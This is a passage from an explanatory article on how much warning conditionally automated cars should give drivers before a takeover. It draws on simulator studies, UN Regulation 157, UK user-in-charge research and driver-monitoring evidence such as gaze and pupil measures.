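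Researchers can also read percentiles from a survival curve, which plots the share of drivers who have not yet taken over against the time since the request. The 95th percentile is the time at which the curve falls to 5 per cent. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, fitted such curves to 30 drivers aged 23 to 38. Each was in a simulated car at 110 km/h when two crashed vehicles came into view on a bend, five seconds ahead. Ten drivers could take over only with the pedals, ten only with the steering wheel and ten only with a button. The 95th percentile on the fitted curves was about 1.7 seconds for the pedals, 3.2 for the wheel and 4.9 for the button. Ten drivers per control is very few, but the gaps are many times larger than any delay researchers have found for a phone call.

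### From the first input to a standstill

All but one of those 30 drivers took over within the five seconds, yet four of them collided, three in the button group and one in the steering group. The button group took an average of 2.5 seconds, which leaves about 76 metres at 110 km/h. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 6.1 metres per second squared. A driver who takes four seconds has 31 metres left and would need 15 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car's brakes and tyres can deliver, so the driver can only steer.

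A budget therefore has to include what comes after the first input, starting with time to understand the scene. In the 2017 Leeds experiment, drivers with a clear view and no task responded to the car ahead an average of 1.25 seconds after taking control. The example allows 1.0 second for this. If a study measured response time to the start of evasive action rather than to the first touch of the controls, its figure already includes this delay, which should not be added again.

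This allowance is the least certain input. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British simulator study, cites earlier research in which drivers needed 3 to 20 seconds to regain awareness of the road. One second may be enough to see that a lane is blocked and that braking is safe, but is unlikely to be enough to check two mirrors and judge the speed of a lorry behind.

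For the manoeuvre, suppose the driver brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared until the car stops. From 30 metres per second this takes ten seconds, but it does not use up ten seconds of the budget. A time budget counts seconds at the car's original speed, and a braking car covers only half as much road on average:

budget used by braking = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30 ÷ (2 × 3) = 5.0 seconds

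The three parts add up as follows:

| Part of the budget | Seconds | Metres at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, 95th percentile | 5.8 | 175 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.0 | 30 |
| Braking to a stop | 5.0 | 150 |
| Total | 11.8 | 355 |

The car would have to sound its takeover request about 355 metres before the obstacle, nearly four times the 90 metres the average driver covers before making a first input.

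Using a 95th percentile for every part of the budget would make it too long, because the driver who is slowest to respond is rarely also the one who brakes most gently. To cover exactly 95 per cent of takeovers, an engineer would need the distribution of total times from the request to the end of the manoeuvre.

### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table changes one input of the example and leaves the others alone. All the values are illustrative.

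| Change | Budget (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 355 |
| Average takeover time instead of the 95th percentile | 9.0 | 270 |
| 99th percentile instead of the 95th | 14.1 | 422 |
| Conversation adds 0.2 s to every takeover | 12.0 | 361 |
| Conversation lengthens every takeover by 6.7 per cent | 12.2 | 367 |
| Driver hesitates over a pedestrian before braking | 13.7 | 412 |
| Driver brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 3 | 9.8 | 295 |
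| Driver steers into a free lane in 4 s instead of stopping | 10.8 | 325 |
| Car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10.2 | 203 |
| Car slows at 1 m/s² from the request until the driver brakes | 9.0 | 271 |

In both conversation rows, the average takeover time rises by 0.2 seconds. The budget grows by 0.2 seconds if talking delays every driver by the same amount, and by 0.4 seconds if it lengthens every driver's time by the same percentage. Either increase is small compared with the effect of covering slower drivers. Moving from the average to the 95th percentile adds 2.8 seconds, and moving to the 99th adds another 2.2.

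In the pedestrian row, the driver slows at 1 m/s² for three seconds while she judges whether the person will move, then brakes at 3 m/s². She needs 207 metres to stop instead of 150, which adds 1.9 seconds to the budget. After their first input, drivers at Villanova spent six to seven seconds longer on the pedestrian than on the crash scene. An engineer cannot add those seconds directly to the budget, because a slowing car covers less road each second.

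The hesitant driver needs almost three seconds more than a driver who steers round a wreck in four seconds. The triggering event can therefore change the time budget several times as much as the conversation does, even when both drivers make their first input at the same moment.

The last row is the most useful to a carmaker. Starting to slow the car gently as soon as it sounds the request saves 84 metres, as much as if every driver responded in the average time. The allowance for understanding the scene could still have a larger effect than everything else in the table, because each extra second of it adds a full second to the budget.

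### Why the budget changes the times

The 3.0-second average must come from an experiment that also gave drivers a time budget. Suppose that budget was seven seconds. The calculated budget is then 11.8 seconds, but drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, so the measured times no longer apply. If the engineer repeats the experiment with a budget of 11.8 seconds, the new times will lead to an even longer budget.

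The older studies suggest that average takeover time rises by about 0.27 seconds per extra second of budget. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread grows with the average (the correlation was 0.82), so the 95th percentile can stay at about 1.945 times the average, as in the example. With 6.0 seconds for understanding and braking, the budget has to satisfy:

budget = 6.0 + 1.945 × (3.0 + 0.27 × (budget − 7))

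Successive rounds of the calculation give 11.8, 14.4 and 15.7 seconds, and the result settles at 17.2 seconds. With the much shallower slope of 0.06 from the recent Leeds braking experiment, it settles at 12.5 seconds.

The 17.2 seconds reflects how long drivers chose to take as well as how long they needed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly. A driver with plenty of time may finish her sentence and check the mirror before taking the wheel, though she could have acted two seconds sooner. Times measured with a short budget understate the time needed, because they show how fast people can act under pressure, including people who grab the wheel before they know what is wrong.

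Longer time budgets may also slow drivers' responses less than a straight-line relationship implies. Liang and colleagues tabulate a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which drivers took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, so the times stopped rising after the 11-second budget. In 2022, Huang and Pitts found almost no difference between budgets of four and seven seconds, with response times of 1.75 and 1.79 seconds.

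The solution is to test time budgets directly, starting with the one from the percentile calculation. The experimenter gives separate groups of drivers that budget, a shorter one and a longer one, then compares how often they collide, how hard they brake and how close they come to the hazard. The best choice is the shortest budget with acceptable results, regardless of how long drivers took to respond under it.

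### Seven, ten and fifteen seconds

Two time budgets from early research are still cited. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed 11 studies in 2015 and judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2017 and thought ten seconds adequate. Seven seconds became a common choice in experiments, although Gold and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that drivers given that long understood the situation poorly.

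The review by Liang and colleagues covers 100 articles published up to 2025 and finds no single time budget that is sufficient in all cases. The 11 studies it compares recommend 5 to 15 seconds, but they differ in speed, hazard, drivers and criteria for success. One study of older people favored 45 seconds over 15 because the participants felt better about it, while another tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 was safe and still efficient.

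Liang and colleagues split the budget into the predicted takeover time and a buffer. They subtract typical takeover times, which average 2.65 seconds, from the recommended budgets and get an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. The total of about 8.7 seconds is close to the 9.0 seconds that the worked example gives for the average takeover time. Covering 95 per cent of takeovers instead of using the average adds nearly three seconds.

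But the six-second buffer is a weak basis for design. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer still, so the recommendation partly reflects where the experimenters stopped. The average buffer also depends heavily on the 15-second recommendation, and drops to 5.3 seconds without it. A 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues tested the buffer more directly by comparing values of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

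Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what drivers need, then slowly get worse. One reason is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The curve is a sketch based on several studies and has no fitted numbers, so engineers can't use it to locate the peak. Liang and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget cannot suit every driver and scene, and favour budgets that change with the driver's state.

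### A motorway exit and a person in the lane

A car that follows a route can predict its motorway exit miles in advance. It can ask the driver to take over 30 seconds ahead, or remind the driver twice, and the only real constraint is that the warning should not seem pointlessly early. The same applies to the end of a mapped zone. For such predictable events, the carmaker can allow enough time for 99 per cent of drivers or more to resume control.

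A pedestrian who steps out two or three seconds ahead leaves no such choice. The next table compares an automated car with a human driver when a person is in the lane and the car is travelling at 108 km/h. The automated car's figures come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane-keeping systems for motorways. Its formula for avoiding a vehicle that cuts in is based on braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. In the table, the driver brakes just as hard, but after 0.88 seconds, the average for undistracted Level 2 drivers in Hwang's experiment.

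| Who brakes | Pedestrian 2 s ahead (60 m) | Pedestrian 3 s ahead (90 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Car, after 0.35 s | Hits at 63 km/h | Stops about 4 m short |
| Watching driver, after 0.88 s | Hits at 80 km/h | Hits at 42 km/h |

A driver watching a film would do worse than either. No warning can be long enough here, because the car cannot give one before the danger exists. The car has to brake by itself and can at most issue a takeover request as it does so.

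At Level 2, the car often won't issue a takeover request because it may not have recognised the hazard, so a carmaker cannot promise the driver any time budget. Emergency braking is then a backup for a driver who responds late. It is badly needed in short events, where some of Hwang's drivers failed to take over successfully even with no task. For longer events, such as when the car detects that lane markings are fading, the budget calculation also applies at Level 2.

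At Level 3, the driver is not a reliable backup if a pedestrian suddenly appears. The car must handle the emergency alone and request a takeover afterwards if it still needs one. The time budget therefore applies to limits the car can predict, and emergency braking covers the rest.

### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 follows the same division. Its original version allowed automated lane keeping up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows it up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The United Nations has notified countries of several further amendments, the latest in January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that another amendment, on using the system across different territories, will go to a vote in March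 2027.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can end with the car at a standstill. According to the Department for Transport study, the driver has ten seconds to take over. She may have less after a severe failure of the system or the car, because the car can then start the manoeuvre without waiting for her.

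The 11.8 seconds in the worked example is the time the driver has to stop before a collision, whereas the ten seconds is the time before the car starts to make itself safe. Within ten seconds, 99.7 per cent of the example's drivers would have made their first input. The six seconds for understanding and braking have to fit inside the ten only if the car cannot stop without help.

The regulation does require the car to stop without help behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane, at any speed it is approved for. If it depended on the driver, at 108 km/h it would have to detect a wreck about 450 metres away, because it would travel 300 metres in the ten seconds and need another 150 to brake at 3 metres per second squared. On a bend or behind a lorry, its sensors could not detect a wreck that far away. A crash scene like Villanova's should therefore not be an emergency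 handover in a car with this system, because the car stops first and the driver can take as long as she likes to decide how to get round.

An "emergency manoeuvre" begins where ordinary braking is no longer enough. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking below 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid. For something stationary in the lane, the threshold in seconds is:

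speed ÷ (2 × 5)

The threshold is 3.0 seconds at 108 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. If a pedestrian appears two or three seconds ahead on a fast road, the time available is at or below the threshold, so the car should respond rather than the driver.

The rule for pedestrians is nevertheless weaker at high speed. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a person who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it need only have strategies to reduce the chance of a collision. To pass the test at 60 km/h, the car must start braking before the person enters the lane. With the cut-in formula's figures, it needs 1.7 seconds to avoid a stationary obstacle at that speed, but someone walking at 5 km/h gets from the edge of a 3.5-metre lane to the middle in under 1.3 seconds.

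The car must also shut off any on-board display the driver is using for something else as soon as the demand sounds. This stops a film but not a conversation with a passenger or caller.

A separate regulation, No. 171 on driver control assistance systems, covers Level 2 systems. The Official Journal of the European Union lists it as in force (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024).

### British drivers with thirty seconds to respond

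In 2022 the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed a new legal role, the "user-in-charge". This person sits at the controls of a self-driving car and can operate them, but is not its driver and does not have to watch the road while the system is on. The Department for Transport study set out to learn what the user-in-charge could safely do during that time and still take over within the ten seconds.

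In the study, 97 people each made eight trips in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. On some trips the car drove at 68 mph in light traffic until a roadworks sign appeared. On others it drove at 37 mph in congestion until the traffic cleared. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert prompted participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe". They had 30 seconds to do so, and nobody told them about the ten-second rule. Before the alert, they had been watching a film, playing Tetris, reading a magazine, doing a puzzle, sipping water, pretending to eat popcorn made of cotton balls, or doing nothing.

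Many participants took over quickly, but some needed more than ten seconds. Takeovers were slower and more variable at the roadworks, though the average difference was under half a second. Participants with phones often took over quickly but kept using them, so a short takeover time did not mean they were driving attentively. Participants seldom checked their mirrors after the takeover request.

The study concludes that ten seconds may not be adequate. The 30-second limit weakens that conclusion, because people with that long and no reason to hurry will use more time than they need. At Loughborough, drivers also had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control, so times from the two sites are not strictly comparable. The results are better evidence that, if nobody tells drivers about the limit, some who are able to take over will still be getting ready when the car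 begins its minimum risk manoeuvre. None of the activities was a conversation or a memory task, so the study cannot show whether a talking driver needs a longer warning.

### The new rules on automated driving systems

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they were not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

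The rules also cover cars that need a human to fall back on. The security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* summarises a parallel global regulation, which separates features that need a fallback user from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring itself to a safe and controlled state if the user does not respond. A proposal in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make clear that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place when they reach the limits of the conditions they can handle.

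According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. A manufacturer whose system hands control back to drivers will probably have to defend its time budget in its safety case. It would need to state which drivers the budget covers, how much time those drivers had when it measured their responses, and what the car does if a driver is still not ready when the time runs out.

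## Adapting the warning to the driver and the hazard

A time budget that covers 95 per cent of takeovers is longer than most drivers need and still too short for a few. A car could time its warning better if it could detect how ready its driver was and identify the hazard ahead. For the driver on her hands-free call, it would have to detect that she is distracted even though she is looking at the road.

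### Narrow gaze and wide pupils

A driver monitoring system uses cameras and other sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and able to take over. At Leeds, such a camera recorded where drivers looked in the 30 seconds before each takeover request. Goodridge and colleagues found that the side-to-side spread of drivers' gaze, measured as a standard deviation, averaged 10.0 degrees when they only watched the road and 5.4 degrees when they also did the 2-back task, a drop of 4.6 degrees (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 6.1). Drivers doing the task looked more at the centre of the road and less at their mirrors.

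Pupils also respond to mental effort. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) analysed 38 drivers from the same experiment in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*. Drivers' pupils averaged 3.83 mm without the task and 4.12 mm with it over each two-minute automated stretch. Only three drivers' pupils shrank during the task, and the researchers estimate that about 90 per cent of drivers would show an increase. Pupil size also fluctuated more during the task, but they expect this in only 82 per cent of drivers.

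### Judging one driver at one moment

These average effects are clear, but a car has to judge one person from a short recording. The 90 per cent means that most people's pupils are larger with the task than without it, not that a car could detect distraction with 90 per cent accuracy. An undistracted driver's pupils are also larger than that driver's average about half the time.

Rough calculations from published estimates give an accuracy of about 60 per cent at best for a car that applies the same pupil-size cut-off to every driver, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy is this low because drivers' normal pupil sizes appear to vary with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 mm, twice the effect of the task. Gaze is more accurate, at roughly 70 per cent for one 30-second recording. Calibrating the system to each driver could improve both figures, but this would first require recordings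 of the driver known to be undistracted.

Even 70 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose drivers are mentally distracted a tenth of the time, and the car classifies them correctly 70 per cent of the time whether they are distracted or not. In 1,000 recordings it would flag 70 of the 100 distracted drivers and 270 of the 900 attentive ones, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

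Judging a driver's attention from their eyes would be harder on real roads. The simulator kept daylight constant, but a tunnel or low sun changes pupil size regardless of what the driver is thinking. A narrow gaze can also be a sign of attention. During the Leeds takeovers, drivers' eyes moved up and down less when the car ahead braked than when it didn't, apparently because they kept watching the road instead of checking the dashboard.

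The 2-back task changed drivers' eye measurements a great deal but barely changed how soon they braked, so even a car that detected mental load perfectly would not have found the slow drivers. The pupil study tested this more directly, using 706 takeovers. Pupils normally widen for a second or two after a signal that matters, and in laboratory tasks a larger response tends to go with a faster reaction. In the simulator, however, the size of the response did not predict reaction time. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that choosing between the pedals, wheel and button added too much variation.

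For each extra millimetre of pupil diameter before the takeover request, drivers' pupils widened by about 0.27 mm less after it, even after the researchers corrected for the tendency of large pupils to shrink anyway. A system that treated a small response as a sign that the driver hadn't noticed the request could therefore be wrong about a driver whose pupils were already wide.

### What the rules and ratings ask for

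European Union law has required distraction warnings in new car models since July 2024. These systems respond when drivers look away from the road, so they won't warn a driver who is talking but still watching it.

Under the 2026 requirements of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, forward collision warnings or automatic braking should allow at least 0.2 seconds more for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one, according to Goodridge and colleagues. That would cover the average delay from talking in a simple braking event. The requirement specifies what the car should do once it has judged the driver distracted, but when the distraction is purely mental, making that judgement is harder than responding to it.

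### Predicting the takeover

A car could predict a driver's takeover directly, without first working out what is on her mind. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to do this with data from a driving simulator. Drivers talked with a passenger, used a phone, read or solved problems while the car drove itself. The researchers recorded the drivers' eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, along with data from the car, and gave them questionnaires about stress and workload.

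For each takeover, the networks received only the ten seconds of data before the request. One network predicted whether the driver would respond (96 per cent accuracy), a second put the takeover time into one of three classes (93 per cent), and a third did the same for takeover quality (83 per cent). Earlier models that Pakdamanian and colleagues review had scored 61 per cent for takeover time and 70 to 79 per cent for takeover quality or readiness, though with different data and numbers of classes.

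Such scores need to be compared with a baseline. If 90 per cent of drivers in a data set respond to the request, a model that always predicts a response is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it ignores every difference between drivers. It also matters whether the test drivers were in the training data, because a carmaker needs predictions for new drivers. DeepTake used the driver's activity, such as reading or talking, as an input. The experimenters knew what the activity was, but a car would have to detect it. Setting a time budget also requires a number of seconds and an estimate of its likely error, which a class such as "slow" does not provide.

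A good prediction of a driver's takeover time would still be useful. In the worked example of the time budget, takeover times averaged 3.0 seconds and the 95th percentile was 5.8. If a model could explain half of the variation in those times (on the logarithmic scale), the 95th percentile for a driver with a typical prediction would fall to 4.6 seconds. For a driver whose predicted time was longer than typical by one standard deviation of the predictions, it would rise to 6.5. The car could then warn the first driver more than a second later than it otherwise would, and the second 0.7 seconds earlier.

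In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues are more cautious about the inputs that such models need. They rate information about the traffic situation, the automation and the driver's hands and feet as "widely validated", but signals of the driver's mental state as only "emerging". They recommend treating mental-state signals as optional because movement and noise disturb the sensors. They are less clear about visual attention, which they also rate as emerging in a table but describe as ready for use in the text.

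### Time budgets that change with the driver

A car that predicts a driver's takeover time also needs a rule for how much extra time to allow. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulator at Delft. The car drove at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request seven seconds before reaching a crash scene, which drivers had to pass in the left lane. Each person did this nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of an n-back task. For the task, they watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one.

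Nobody crashed, but when drivers later moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, most wanted more than seven seconds. Denser traffic made the time feel shorter. The n-back task made drivers feel less safe and brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they wanted (p = 0.17).

The researchers report that takeovers went best when drivers had a buffer of five to six seconds left after their first deliberate input. But every driver had the same seven-second time budget, so the drivers with that buffer were those who took over within one to two seconds. The result may show only that people who respond quickly also drive more smoothly. Testing the effect of a longer buffer would require varying the time budget.

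From drivers' preferences, Liang and colleagues derived a simple rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30. They also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets:

preferred budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

| Predicted takeover time (s) | Budget from the rule (s) | Budget from the line (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.35 | 7.86 |
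| 3.0 | 9.35 | 8.72 |
| 3.1 | 8.40 | 8.81 |
| 5.0 | 10.30 | 10.44 |

The rule oddly gives a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds almost a second less time than one predicted to need 3.0. The straight line avoids this and would be the better starting point.

The rule came 13 per cent closer to drivers' preferences than a fixed seven seconds did. This is weak support for adapting the time budget, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done as well. The preferences also came from the same experiment that produced the rule, and no driver has yet tried an adaptive budget. The researchers limit the idea to situations that are not time-critical.

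### Asking the driver to watch before a crossing

A car's map shows where pedestrians cross, even though the car can't predict a particular pedestrian. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this information to prepare drivers in a simulator in Munich. They recruited 41 people and analysed data from 38. The participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove through a town at 50 km/h.

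In one drive, the car gave a monitoring request 12 seconds before each zebra crossing. A voice said "Please monitor", but the car kept driving itself. At two of the five crossings, pedestrians then walked out from behind a bus stop or truck, and a takeover request followed seven seconds after the monitoring request. In a comparison drive, drivers got only the takeover request, five seconds before the car would hit the pedestrians. Half the drivers started with each version.

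| Average | With monitoring request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel, relative to takeover request (s) | −0.38 | 2.64 |
| Start of braking after takeover request (s) | 1.86 | 2.30 |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 2.83 | 2.56 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

Drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner with the monitoring request, a gain several times as large as the delay that a purely mental task causes in urgent braking. They braked needlessly at one of 114 empty crossings, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the system with this extra alert.

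Most of the alert's benefit probably came from getting drivers to look up from the tablet and put their hands on the wheel. A driver on a call already has her eyes on the road, so she would probably gain less. The alert would still get her hands on the wheel sooner and give her a reason to stop talking.

In the experiment's final drive, pedestrians crossed after a monitoring request but no takeover request followed, as might happen if the car's sensors missed them. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been waiting for the takeover request. The other drivers braked after an average of 2.37 seconds, compared with 1.82 seconds the previous time they encountered pedestrians and received both alerts, even though they had since had more practice. Lu and colleagues suggest that drivers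 had learned to respond to the takeover request rather than to the pedestrians.

The timing of the first alert matters too. In 7 of 68 cases with usable eye tracking, drivers had gone back to their game by the time the takeover request sounded. Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on two-stage warnings by J. Zhang and colleagues, in which drivers preferred a seven-second gap between alerts and paid more attention to their other task when the gap was nine seconds.

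It is also unclear how long drivers would keep obeying the monitoring requests. The drives lasted about 14 minutes, and pedestrians forced a takeover at two in five crossings. A commuter who passes ten crossings a day and has to take over once a month would hear about 300 requests for each takeover. Lu and colleagues cite two studies, from 2016 and 2017, which found that drivers trust warnings less when false alarms are frequent, the "cry wolf" effect. The car could limit this by giving the request only where and when its map and traffic data suggest that people are likely to cross.

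### Telling the driver what to do

A takeover request can also give the driver more information. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, in which 45 people watched videos of a self-driving car and responded with two buttons. A coloured cue showed either whether they would have to change lane or change speed, or only that they would have to do one of the two. In half the trials, they then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before responding to the driving task. This stood in for a distraction such as a phone ringing just after a takeover request.

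People took 585 milliseconds to respond after an informative cue and 628 after a general one. The informative cue made responses 50 milliseconds faster without an interruption and 37 milliseconds faster with one. Interruptions reduced this advantage only for part of the first half of the session, so practice seems to have helped.

At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the 43 milliseconds saved. But the participants had no traffic to look at and knew that every cue would lead to a task. A driver who has to find the reason for a warning in a real scene might gain more from hearing "person ahead", but might also be misled for longer if the warning is wrong. The experiment can't show whether either is true.

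Berger and colleagues also recommend that cars block incoming calls and mute music when they request a takeover. If a call is already in progress through the car's own speakers, the car could mute the caller as the tone sounds. It can detect such a call without measuring the driver's pupils. Muting the call would not silence a passenger, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps, but it would be inexpensive and is unlikely to go badly wrong.

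### Earlier warnings for pedestrians

The Villanova researchers proposed that cars warn drivers earlier when the hazard is a pedestrian. Their experiment can't show how many seconds earlier, because the pedestrian and the crash scene differed in too many other ways.

A car also cannot warn earlier about a pedestrian who has only just stepped out, but it can warn about a place where pedestrians might step out, as it did in the Munich experiment. The proposal is therefore reasonable for crossings, school entrances and people the car has already detected near the kerb.

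A longer warning would be easier to justify if its length depended on what the driver has to work out. A driver may need less time to respond to a person standing still in an otherwise empty road than to a wreck beside a lane of fast traffic. In the Delft experiment, the hazard was always a crash scene, but traffic changed how much time drivers wanted. A rule based only on whether a pedestrian is present would miss this effect of traffic.

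### A light task while the car drives

The Villanova team also proposed giving drivers a light, structured task during automated driving. The best support comes from the longer experiments by Mishler and Chen and by Mahajan and colleagues, in which occasional questions or talk helped people stay attentive.

The Leeds results show two drawbacks of a continuous task. Drivers doing the 2-back task had a narrower gaze, which is a serious drawback at Level 2. Their pupils also didn't respond to the hazard. Without the task, drivers' pupils were about 0.07 mm larger during takeovers in which the car ahead braked than in those where it didn't, but with the task there was no difference. The researchers suggest that the pupils were already near their limit, so this doesn't prove that the drivers had no mental effort to spare, but it doesn't support keeping them busy either.

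Short, occasional tasks that direct the driver's eyes to the road are therefore worth trying. For example, the car could ask what the lorry in the next lane is doing, rather than asking the driver to recall the digit before last in a series. It should also stop asking questions well before a takeover it can predict. An experiment is still needed to compare such questions with silence after 20 minutes or more of automation. It should also measure how drivers handle a hazard when the car doesn't ask them to take over, because the questions might keep them awake but teach them to wait for the car to speak.

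### When the car misjudges the driver

If a car wrongly judges an attentive driver to be distracted, it gives a needless warning or asks her to take over a little early, and the main danger is that drivers start ignoring its warnings. Mistaking a distracted driver for a ready one can leave her with less time than she needs. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues add that a time budget assumes something about what the driver can do, so when it is too short, some of the blame for a crash may lie with the system's design. They recommend that cars present time budgets to drivers as uncertain estimates.

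Carmakers could gain only a little by adapting the warning to mental distraction. In the worked example, conversation lengthened the budget by 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. A carmaker could add 0.4 seconds for everyone, which at 108 km/h means sounding the request 12 metres sooner, and would not need to detect conversation. The gain might be larger if further research finds longer delays when drivers have to choose between braking and changing lane.

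Adapting the warning to conditions the car can measure more reliably is more promising. Dense traffic, a phone in the hand and hands off the wheel can each add around half a second or more to the takeover time, and sensors can detect all three without inferring what the driver is thinking. Even then, the safest arrangement is to start with a fixed time budget long enough for a slow driver and let the car only add to it. If the system wrongly classifies a driver as ready, she still has as much time as she would have had without it.
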